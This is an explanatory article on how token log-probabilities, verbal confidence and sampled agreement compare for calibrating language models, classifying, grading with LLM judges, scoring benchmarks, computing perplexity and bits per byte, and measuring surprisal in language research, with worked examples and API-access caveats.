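Training can improve these scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained reasoning models to give better confidence estimates. On questions unlike those in training, calibration error fell from 0.305 to 0.182 when the researchers averaged verbal confidence over the samples that agreed with the majority answer. But this training requires fine-tuning the model, which a customer can do only if the provider allows it.

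*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* shows how such training can fail. The idea was to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, then train Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply the confidence that the ten samples implied. The model got 963 questions right all ten times and 729 wrong all ten times. Almost all the training targets ended up at high confidence, so the model's best strategy was to write 95% whatever the question. (The researchers later rescued the method with a change they devised after seeing this result.)

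### Comparisons on the same model

Several 2026 studies tested text-only scores and token probabilities on the same models. They include the studies by Merdjanovska and colleagues and by Kim and Kang, and one by Ou and colleagues that covered 21 methods, among them verbal confidence. The table gives averages over four classification datasets for Merdjanovska and colleagues, averages over five open-weight models and four question sets for Kim and Kang, and the result of a single test for Ou and colleagues.

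| Study | Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merdjanovska and colleagues | Label's token probability | 0.623 | 0.283 |
| | Verbal confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 |
| | Agreement of four samples | 0.573 | 0.296 |
| Kim and Kang | Answer's token probability, length-normalised | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| | Verbal confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Ou and colleagues | Answer's sequence probability | 0.692 | 0.280 |
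| | Verbal confidence | 0.573 | 0.298 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.806 | 0.088 |

Verbal confidence performed better than token probability when the model chose a label, but worse when it wrote an answer. Agreement among four samples performed worst on labels. Four samples can produce only a few different scores, and a chat model that puts nearly all its probability on one label will usually give that label all four times.

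Even the result on labels depends on the measure. Merdjanovska and colleagues also rejected progressively more of the least confident answers and averaged the accuracy of those that remained. On this measure, token probability scored 0.723 and verbal confidence 0.713.

How well token probabilities measure confidence also depends on the text that precedes the answer when they are calculated. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed and changed only that text. After the bare question, the token probability had an average AUROC of 0.568, well below verbal confidence. After the prompt that had produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence, its AUROC was 0.757. The change clearly reversed which of the two measures did better in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. With a prompt that asked only for a short answer, the token probability's advantage over verbal confidence shrank to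 0.019.

I would give the 0.757 figure more weight here, because the log-probabilities an API returns for generated text are conditional on the prompt that produced it. To score the same answer after a different prompt, a user would need prompt log-probabilities.

The two kinds of score can also be combined. When a model writes "95%", the log-probabilities show how likely it was to write other digits instead. Merdjanovska and colleagues averaged over those digits, which increased the number of distinct scores on SST-2 from eight to 630. They could then reach 98% accuracy by rejecting 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%.

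All of these scores may be too unreliable on very hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested gpt-4.1-mini on 50 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for verbal confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but there were too few questions to show that the scores really differ. On 50 competition mathematics problems, the researchers could extract a verbal confidence for only three.

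### What ten samples cost

Suppose a company has 10,000 questions of 200 tokens each, and its provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Asking for a percentage adds 50 input tokens and 10 output tokens to each question.

| Method | Answers of 20 tokens | Answers of 2,000 tokens, including reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with log-probabilities | $6 | $204 |
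| One answer with verbal confidence | $8 | $206 |
| Ten samples in separate calls | $60 | $2,040 |

Ten separate calls cost ten times as much as one, whatever the provider charges. If the provider returns all ten replies from one call and charges for the prompt once, the totals fall to $24 and $2,004. This helps with short answers, where the prompt makes up most of the bill, but barely helps with long ones.

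Grouping free-form answers by meaning costs extra. Even if all ten answers to a question agree, confirming this takes nine comparisons, or 90,000 across all questions. At 100 input tokens and one output token per comparison, this adds about $19.

For short answers, the difference in cost is small enough that many companies could pay it. Reasoning makes the difference much larger, but a reasoning model's log-probabilities may be misleading or unavailable anyway. The realistic choice is then between verbal confidence for $206 and agreement among sampled answers, which costs $2,040, or about $816 with four samples.

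### Auditing calibration with one query per question

Sometimes a user only needs to know whether a model's probabilities are calibrated overall, without a score for each answer. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure this with one call per question, on an API that hides probabilities but accepts logit biases.

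The method works on true-or-false questions. The model answers "A" for true or "B" for false, and the software always picks the likelier token. If *S* is the hidden probability of "A" and *t* is a threshold, then

$$S \ge t \iff z_A - z_B \ge \ln\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a threshold of 0.8, the right-hand side is ln 4, or 1.39, so the user adds a bias of -1.39 to "A". If the model still answers "A", the unbiased probability of "A" was at least 0.8. Adding a further 50 to the biases of both tokens keeps the model from writing anything else.

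Repeating this with different thresholds would find the probability by binary search but take several calls per question. Plaud and colleagues instead divide the questions into groups and use one threshold per group. Suppose that in a group of 1,000 questions with a threshold of 0.6, the model answers "A" to 700, and 560 of those statements are true. In another group of 1,000 with a threshold of 0.8, it answers "A" to 500, and 430 are true. Subtracting the second group's counts from the first's gives about 200 statements per thousand with probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8, of which about 130 are true. Since 65% are true, compared with a midpoint of 70%, the model is slightly overconfident in this range. Adding up these gaps across all ranges gives an estimate of the calibration error.

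The researchers tested this on four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, treating them as if they were behind a restricted API. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, the calibration error calculated from the real probabilities was 0.060. The audit's estimate of this figure was typically off by 0.012, compared with 0.404 for verbal confidence and 0.371 for a single sample per question. The audit was the most accurate single-call method in six of eight tests. Both exceptions involved Qwen2.5, whose probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1, so even one sample gave a fair estimate.

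The same answers can be used to choose a temperature that improves calibration. With one call per question, this method achieved, on average, over 98% of the improvement possible with the real probabilities. Binary search needed five or six calls to do as well.

The audit measures calibration over a whole dataset, so a company can't use it to decide which answers to check. It also requires more data than direct access. According to the paper's upper bounds, reducing the mean squared error tenfold takes about 316 times as many questions, compared with 32 times when the probabilities are visible. Because the bias of 50 applies to every token, the model can't write out any reasoning before it answers.

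Whether anyone can use the method on a commercial model depends on the service. Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, write that most commercial providers no longer let users bias logits. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) cites documentation for the logit-bias setting in major serving programs and hosted APIs. OpenAI's chat API reference also describes the setting, though it may not work with every model.

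Some of the models that might accept logit biases also return log-probabilities, which makes the audit unnecessary for them. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained first-token log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but the other closed services it tried rejected the request or returned nothing usable. The audit is therefore useful only on services that have withdrawn log-probabilities but kept logit bias. There may be few of these, because Carlini and colleagues used logit bias to extract model parameters, which gives providers worried about copying a reason to withdraw both.

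## Classification, ranking and grading

A language model can classify an item if the prompt describes the item, lists the permitted labels and stops where the label should go. Suppose a bank asks a model whether each of two payments is fraudulent. For the first, the model gives "fraud" a probability of 0.30 and "not fraud" 0.70. For the second, the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.99. If the bank has text-only access and uses a temperature of 0, it receives "not fraud" both times. Log-probabilities would let it have a person review the first payment and approve the second automatically.

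The bank can also choose the threshold. If a missed fraud costs $100 and a manual check costs $5, a check is worthwhile whenever the probability of fraud is above 0.05. The expected loss is $30 for the first payment and $1 for the second. This arithmetic assumes the probabilities are calibrated, which they often aren't after post-training. The bank can instead choose a threshold by testing several on past payments whose outcomes it knows.

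Dong gives Google's customers two rules of this kind. The first is to accept a label only if its probability is above a threshold such as 90%. The second is to flag an item for review if the log-probabilities of the top two labels are too close. The bank's two payments have gaps of 0.85 and 4.60, so a minimum gap of 2 would flag only the first payment.

Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured how many answers such a threshold lets through. They had a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model answer 10,705 questions, nearly all about a supplied passage, and it got 81% right. They then looked for the threshold at which the accepted answers were 90% or 95% accurate:

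| Score | AUROC | Accepted at 90% accuracy | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token log-probability of the answer | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% |
| Confidence the model wrote with its answer | 0.57 | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest trained on the text | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% |
| Classifier trained on the hidden state | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% |

The written confidence took only eight distinct values, and no threshold on it reached 90%. A larger model would probably give more useful written confidence. The random forest did as well as the log-probabilities without special access, but it learned from about 75,000 graded answers. On six other question sets, neither method could accept more than 0.3% of the answers at 95% accuracy.

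### Several wordings for one label

A label's probability can be spread over tokens that differ only in capitals or a leading space. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean yes, and separately of all those that mean no. If the two totals are *Y* and *N*, the probability of a yes verdict is

$$\frac{Y}{Y + N}$$

Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.40, "yes" 0.15 and "No" 0.42. The most likely token is "No", but the formula gives yes a probability of 0.57. The sum omits any variant outside a top-20 list.

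This works only if the user can list the variants. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) studied questions whose answers can be worded in too many ways to list. One asks what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which is correct but isn't an option. That leaves little for "Whirlpool bath", and "Puddle" can get a higher probability because it is a more common word. They call this effect surface form competition.

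Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase, such as "the answer is:".

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid \text{question})}{P(y \mid \text{neutral phrase})}$$

Suppose "Puddle" has a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.0004 after the neutral phrase, while "Whirlpool bath" has probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.00001. The question makes "Puddle" 5 times as likely and "Whirlpool bath" 50 times as likely, so "Whirlpool bath" has the higher corrected score.

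With the largest GPT-3 model, the correction raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 61.0% to 66.7% on CommonsenseQA. But it lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier part of another science test. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, the correction lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while plain length normalisation raised it to 77.2%. A user therefore needs some labelled examples to find which score suits the task.

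*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that competition between synonyms can't change the answer if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. If the two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.20, the remaining 0.25 could all belong to synonyms of the second option and the first would still win.

Labels of more than one token also need deeper access. Suppose the labels are "not fraud" and "suspected fraud", and the model writes "not fraud". Top-k log-probabilities show how likely "suspected" was as the first token, but not how likely "fraud" would have been after it, because the model didn't generate "suspected". Scoring the whole label requires prompt log-probabilities, and the correction by Holtzman and colleagues requires them twice for each option. The usual workaround is to name the labels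 "A" and "B", so that each is a single token.

### Labels that start with an advantage

A model can favor one label before it sees any text to classify, even when each label is a single token. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 one positive and one negative review as examples, then "N/A" in place of a review to classify. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, whereas an unbiased classifier would have given it 50%.

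"Calibrate Before Use" found that language models favor labels that are frequent in the prompt, appear near its end, or were common in the training data. When sorting texts evenly divided among 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". Reordering the same four examples in the prompt could change a smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy on movie reviews from 54.3% to 93.4%.

The biases mostly shift all the probabilities in one direction, so moving the threshold can recover much of the lost accuracy. For one prompt, requiring a probability of 0.68 for "Positive" instead of 0.50 gave an accuracy of 94%. Zhao and colleagues also found a way to correct the shift without labelled data. They divided each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label when the input is "N/A", then rescaled the results to sum to 1. If the "N/A" probabilities are 0.618 for "Positive" and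 0.382 for "Negative", a review with probabilities of 0.58 and 0.42 ends up with 0.46 and 0.54, so its label changes to "Negative". The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

These models are old, and a newer one may have smaller biases. A user can check with one extra call if the API returns log-probabilities. Without log-probabilities, the only direct way to move the threshold is logit bias, where it is still available. A bias of -0.75 on "Positive" has the same effect as a threshold of 0.68.

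### When the first token is not the answer

All of this assumes that the model begins its reply with the label, but chat models often begin with "Sure" or decline to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested six chat models on MMLU. The option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the option the model chose in its written answer on between 9.0% and 51.4% of questions. The mismatch was largest for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens.

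On opinion-survey questions, where refusals are common, the mismatch between Llama 2's first tokens and its written answers fell from 66.2% in the smallest model to 13.3% in the largest. But a prompt that gave "Answer: C" as an example of the format led the largest model to rank "C" as the most likely first token about 85% of the time, though its written answers were spread more evenly. The follow-up *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were also more robust than first-token answers to changes in the question, except in a model where the two already agreed.

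A program can avoid the mismatch by finding the label in the reply and reading the log-probabilities at that position. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), which has ChatGPT grade academic work, gives an example reply, "Score: 3*", in which the grade is the fourth token. At the first position, "3" had a probability of only 0.06%, because the model was nearly certain to write "Score" or a formatting mark. The grade is harder to find when the reply includes reasoning that contains other digits. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) searches for the text "Score:" and, if that fails, takes the last digit from 1 to 5 in the reply.

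Structured output makes this much easier. This API setting forces the reply into a fixed format, such as a JSON record with one field for the label. Alves and Vermeersch used such a format, and their AUROC of 0.80 comes from the answer field alone. Averaging over the whole record, including its punctuation and a longer explanation, gave 0.64. Dong's example for Gemini also combines a list of permitted labels with log-probabilities. The open-source library structured-logprobs exists only to attach log-probabilities to structured replies from OpenAI's API.

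In January 2026, a developer who wanted log-probabilities as a simple confidence signal for classification labels reported on OpenAI's user forum that they had stopped working with structured output. According to the post, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a plain reply but none when structured output was on, even with reasoning turned off. GPT-4.1 returned them in both cases. In another thread, *Missing logprobs in Chat Completions response*, someone replying on OpenAI's behalf wrote that its team was looking into missing log-probabilities and had no date for a fix.

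*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* describes a similar problem with Google's models. A user gets log-probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in Dong's guide, but not from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. These are reports from individual users, and the OpenAI failure looks more like a bug than a policy, but the reports show that people had built classifiers using log-probabilities and noticed when the feature disappeared.

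### From ranking to grading

A user can rank items by the probability of a label, for example by listing payments from most to least likely to be fraud. Users can also rank texts by their own log-probability, which assumes that better texts are more probable. *STRIVE* (2026) tried this with Qwen3-30B, ranking four candidates by how plausibly each fits a described event. The best version of this method was 48% accurate, while the much smaller Qwen3-4B reached 58% when asked to judge the candidates. An unusual but plausible candidate has a low probability, so ranking by log-probability places it too low.

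A model used to judge other texts usually gives a grade, and most replies contain a single whole number. Liu, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *G-EVAL*, noticed that one grade, such as 3 out of 5, often dominates, which produces many ties. They replaced the written grade with the expected grade, weighting each possible grade *s* by its probability:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i)\, s_i$$

Suppose a judge grades two summaries with these probabilities:

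| | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Written grade | Expected grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 3 | 3.35 |
| Summary B | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 3 | 2.65 |

The written grades tie, but Summary A's expected grade is 0.70 higher. With GPT-3.5, expected grades raised the average rank correlation with human ratings of summaries from 0.346 to 0.401. GPT-4 didn't return log-probabilities, so Liu and colleagues sampled each grade 20 times, which raised the correlation only from 0.502 to 0.514. *Iterative Critique-Refine Framework for Enhancing LLM Personalization* (2025) estimated its grades in the same way. Twenty samples are often enough to estimate an expected grade, because a mean is easier to estimate than the probability of a rare token. For Summary A, the standard error would be 0.13, which is small compared with the gap.

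Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) ran the most thorough test, in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*. They gave judges pairs of responses for which people had already picked the better one. The expected grade was more accurate than the single most likely grade in 92 of 120 comparisons. When the judge graded each response separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the expected grade raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of such pairs, from 84.0% to 88.0% for GPT-4o and from 72.2% to 79.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

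Almost all of this gain came from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely grades tied on 17% of the pairs, and the expected grade picked the right response in 72% of those. A tie counts as half a correct answer, so breaking ties adds about 3.7 of the 4 percentage points. A finer scale didn't help, since GPT-4o still tied on 20% of pairs when it could give any grade from 1 to 99.

Having the judge write an explanation before grading removed much of the benefit. The spread of GPT-4o's grades fell by more than half, and Llama's accuracy with expected grades dropped from 79.3% to 72.7%. This is consistent with how a reasoning trace can determine an answer before the model writes it.

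Safety researchers use expected grades too. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) has GPT-4o grade responses from 0 to 100 for how well they fit human values. If the judge gives "30" a probability of 60% and "40" a probability of 40%, the response scores 34. A top-20 list can't cover all 101 grades, but the missing grades usually have little effect on the average. Missing grades matter more in methods that use the log-probabilities themselves. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* uses such a method and has to fill in an arbitrary probability of 0.00001 when Gemini 2.5 Flash leaves out a grade.

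Judges can also score a checklist. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the judge answer "Yes" or "No" for one criterion at a time and converts the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers into a score from 0 to 1. A gap of 0.85 in favour of "Yes" gives 0.70, so a criterion that the response probably meets counts for less than one it certainly meets.

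An expected grade still hides some information. A text graded 3 with certainty and a text equally likely to be graded 1 or 5 both have an expected grade of 3, although readers would disagree far more about the second. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) trains judges so that their grade probabilities match the spread of grades from human raters. *JudgeMoE* (2026) combines the full distributions of several judges and finds that much of the useful signal lies in the distributions themselves.

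Users who receive only text can break ties by showing the judge both responses and asking which is better. In tests by Wang, Zhang and Choi, GPT-4o scored 89.7% this way without log-probabilities, compared with 88.0% for expected grades assigned to each response separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 58.9%, or 68.9% when it wrote an explanation first, so the method needs a strong judge. It is also expensive for long lists. Grading 100 texts takes 100 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the first response, takes 9,900.

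## Benchmarks, perplexity and language research

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to compare models. Free-form answers are hard to mark because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best automatic tools for checking whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models. Multiple-choice questions avoid this circularity, and researchers can use log-probabilities to mark them without the model writing anything.

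Biderman and colleagues develop the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks. To mark a multiple-choice question, the program joins the question and one of the answers into a single text and runs the model on it once. It reads off the log-probability of each answer token, given everything before it, and adds them up. After doing this for every answer, it picks the one with the highest total. With *x* for the question and $a_{i,j}$ for the *j*th token of answer *i*, the model's choice is

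$$\arg\max_i \sum_{j} \log P(a_{i,j} \mid x, a_{i,<j})$$

Longer answers tend to have lower totals, so the harness also reports a version that divides each total by the answer's length in bytes. (A byte is a unit of storage, and an ordinary English letter takes one.) Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in to make sugar, and the model gives "Nitrogen" a log-probability of -2.6 and "Carbon dioxide" -2.8. "Nitrogen" has the higher total, but dividing by 8 and 14 bytes gives -0.325 and -0.200, so "Carbon dioxide" scores higher after the adjustment. Dividing by the number of tokens would also correct for length, but models split text into tokens differently, while an answer's length in bytes is the same for every model.

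The model didn't write any of these answers, so this method needs prompt log-probabilities. Where an API doesn't return them, evaluators can label the answers A to D in the prompt, as in classification, and check which letter the model gives the highest probability. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning with fables, found that GPT-4o's 20 most likely tokens consistently included the answer letters. A user with text-only access can have the model write the letter.

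Changing to letters can change the score a great deal, however. Biderman and colleagues tested both formats on the harder part of ARC, a set of science questions that nearly all have four options:

| Model | Scoring the answer text | Scoring the letter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 38.0% | 26.6% |
| Falcon 7B | 40.2% | 25.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.5% | 42.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.1% | 72.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.7% | 81.3% |

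GPT-NeoX and Falcon did little better than guessing with letters. On the easier part of ARC, GPT-NeoX scored 72.4% on answer texts and 26.5% on letters. Biderman and colleagues looked at what it wrote and concluded that it was failing to follow the format. They note that if letters had been the standard from the start, researchers could have blamed its training data for a problem with the test. The two Mistral models did much better with letters, perhaps because they can compare the options before choosing.

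### What evaluation tools do without log-probabilities

According to lm-evaluation-harness' *API Model Backend*, the harness supports likelihood and multiple-choice tasks only on completion endpoints, which continue a supplied text, and not on chat endpoints, which take a list of messages. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* adds that the endpoint must support both log-probabilities and "echo", a setting that returns the prompt along with the reply.

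Evaluators of closed models therefore usually have the model generate an answer, then extract its choice from the text. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, ranks answers by likelihood on open-weight models but scores generated answers on closed ones, so a gap between an open and a closed model could come from the models or from the scoring. *Global PIQA* (2025), which tests common sense in more than 100 languages, has a better rule for choosing the method. It uses likelihoods for base models and generated answers for all instruction-tuned models, open or closed, and recommends generation for most purposes.

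Biderman and colleagues warn that benchmark results based on generated answers vary with the prompt and with the rules for extracting an answer, and that running large benchmarks through an API is expensive for independent researchers. Those who can't afford it have to trust the developer's own figures. But generating answers is closer to how people use chat models, so the loss of log-probabilities seems modest when comparing current chat models. The loss is much larger for base models, which often can't follow the instructions, and for measures that can't be computed from text alone.

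### Perplexity and bits per byte

Perplexity, one of these measures, indicates how well a model predicts a given text, such as a set of news articles. Calculating it requires a log-probability for every token of the text. These can't realistically be estimated from samples, because ordinary text contains many words to which the model assigns a low probability.

Perplexity averages over tokens, so it is misleading for comparing models with different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a log-probability of -16. The first splits it into 8 tokens, so its average log-probability per token is -2 and its perplexity is $e^2$, or 7.39. The second splits it into 10 tokens, so its average is -1.6 and its perplexity is 4.95. The second model looks better although both predicted the sentence equally well.

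Bits per byte removes this difference by dividing by the number of bytes, *B*, and converting from natural logarithms to base 2:

$$\text{BPB} = -\frac{1}{B \ln 2} \sum_i \ln P(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

Both models now get 16 / (40 × 0.693), or 0.58 bits per byte. A lower number means better prediction, as with perplexity.

Perplexity on a long document also depends on how the harness splits it. If a model can read 2,048 tokens at once, the harness splits a 4,500-token document into three pieces, and the model has to predict the start of the second and third pieces without seeing the text before them. This favours models that can read more at once. Overlapping the pieces gives most tokens more context, but it can multiply the computation, so the harness doesn't do it. Two published perplexities for the same model and text can therefore differ, and researchers who can't rerun the model have no way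 to find out why.

### Smooth measures and the dispute over emergence

Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, seem to appear suddenly as models grow. Small models fail almost every question, and a larger one gets most of them right. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps often come from how researchers score the answers.

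Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$.

| Probability of each token | Average number of correct tokens | Probability of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 3% |
| 0.70 | 3.50 | 17% |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 59% |
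| 0.99 | 4.95 | 95% |

The second column rises steadily, while the third stays low and then shoots up. According to an article in Quanta Magazine, the researchers applied this idea to addition and found that larger models improved gradually when they gave credit for partly correct digits. They also examined the metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that most showed no emergence.

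Giving partial credit for correct digits requires only the output text. A multiple-choice answer cannot be partly correct, so a smooth score has to use the probability of the correct option. Sampling can estimate this probability if the model answers with a letter and the API samples at a temperature of 1, because the chance of drawing the correct letter is then exactly its probability. One sample per question over 1,000 questions estimates the average probability with a standard error of at most 0.016. Sampling fails when the researcher needs the probability of a full answer text, because an answer with a log-probability of -20 would appear about once in 500 million samples.

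Later work found jumps that remain even with a smooth score. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models at several points during training on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. Besides accuracy, it measured the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors of the probabilities. If a model gives four options probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is correct, the score is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 0.50. All three measures stayed flat until the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a threshold, and then improved. Part of this jump may come from the answer format, since MMLU normally requires choosing a letter, and weak models can choose the wrong letter even when they can answer the question in words.

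*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from different random starting points and scored each by the lowest log-probability it gave any token in the correct answer. Although this score is continuous, the models still fell into separate clusters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticises the threshold used in the BIG-Bench analysis. Four models of increasing size that scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would not have counted as showing emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump.

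The 2023 argument therefore explains some sudden jumps but not all. A smooth score also isn't necessarily the right measure for users, since a sum with four of its five digits correct is still wrong.

Smoothness doesn't guarantee that researchers can predict a score, either. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, trace the difficulty to the probabilities that models give to wrong answers. For example, a larger model might raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.04 but raise the probability of one wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.05. It would then get wrong a question that the smaller model got right. To forecast accuracy, a researcher has to forecast the probabilities of the wrong answers too, which requires log-probabilities for all the options.

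In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of score matters by comparing ways of scoring 26 existing models, each with 2 billion parameters, at 11 points during training. The tests covered 80 tasks in Norwegian, Finnish, French and Spanish. They judged each scoring method by whether its scores rose with training, were clearly above chance and ranked the models consistently. The probability of the correct answer won 93% of its comparisons with other measures, and accuracy won 6%.

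On three larger models (7 to 9 billion parameters), the figures were 63% and 37%. Accuracy even did better than probability on the first criterion, because it rose more reliably with training. Smooth scores thus help most when models are still weak. Three models are too few to say where the advantage ends, and meeting the criteria doesn't prove that a method measures the right ability.

The choice of scoring method can still reverse a decision about training data. Qian and colleagues ranked six Norwegian models, each trained on a different collection of text, using two scoring methods that differed in several ways, including the measure and the answer format. The collection that came first under one method came last under the other. Developers who make such decisions have their own models' weights, so API limits don't affect them, but outsiders who want to follow the progress of closed models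 need log-probabilities.

### Asking about language and measuring it directly

Linguists use probabilities to test whether a model has learned a rule of grammar. They take two sentences that differ in one respect, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and check which one the model gives the higher probability. With text-only access, they have to ask the model which sentence is better. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) tested whether the two methods agree.

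They used three Flan-T5 models from Google, with 80 million to 3 billion parameters, and three GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models from OpenAI. (They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4, whose API returned no token probabilities.) There were four tasks:

| Task | Material | Direct measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple sentences and 222 news items | Log-probability of the real last word |
| Choose between two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow" or "interview" | Which word is likelier |
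| Judge one sentence at a time | 735 pairs testing English grammar | Which sentence of the pair is likelier |
| Choose between two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is likelier |

For each task, Hu and Levy also wrote three prompts that posed the task as a question or an instruction. Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. One exception was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. Direct measurement and prompting also agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

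The single-sentence task favours direct measurement, which compares both sentences of a pair, while the prompt shows only one. When the prompt showed both, accuracy improved for every model that had done better than chance, but direct measurement was usually still more accurate. Both methods used log-probabilities, so text-only access didn't cause the gap. After their prompts, Hu and Levy read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", or "1" and "2", whereas direct measurement used the probability of the sentence itself.

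This matters because linguists had drawn strong conclusions from prompting. One group had asked GPT-3 to judge unusual sentences and concluded that its understanding of even common words was seriously deficient. Hu and Levy argue that such a failure is not conclusive, since a model may have learned a rule and still be unable to answer questions about it. They compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, what the speaker does on a given occasion. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects that distinction for language models, arguing that their behaviour directly reflects their competence, but the methods give different results whether or not the distinction applies.

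Direct measurement can also underestimate a model. In a preliminary test in Chinese, GPT-3.5 was about 60% accurate at choosing between two sentences when measured directly and 80% accurate when prompted. Hu and Levy suggest that a model trained mainly for English may need more Chinese context than a bare sentence provides.

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) returned to word prediction and grammar. It treats answering a question about a sentence as an extra task on top of the language itself, and argues that this demand hides what smaller models can do. If so, the gap between questioning a model and measuring its probabilities directly may be narrower in today's largest models. Outsiders usually can't get the prompt log-probabilities they would need to check this in those models.

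Researchers still resort to asking a model questions when they cannot measure a probability directly. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* measures how irrelevant or invalid material in a prompt affects the probability of an agent's action. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the researchers could not score the action itself, so they asked the model whether the context supported the action and compared the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no". The paper calls this a weaker test that is not equivalent to its main one. Only two of the three wordings of the question reliably returned both log-probabilities.

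### Surprisal and reading time

Psychologists of language use log-probabilities to study people. According to one group of theories, a word takes effort to read largely because it is hard to predict from what came before. The measure of this is surprisal, the negative log-probability of the word:

$$S(w_t) = -\log P(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, a word with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.61. If a word consists of several tokens, its surprisal is the sum of the tokens' surprisals. Researchers then test whether people spend longer on words with higher surprisal.

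Contrary to earlier studies, Oh and Schuler (2022) found in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...?* that models with lower perplexity predict reading times worse. They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, on two sets of reading data. In one, 181 people read ten stories at their own pace. In the other, an eye-tracker recorded ten people reading newspaper editorials. For each model, the researchers first predicted reading times from simple facts such as a word's length and position, then measured how much adding surprisal improved the prediction.

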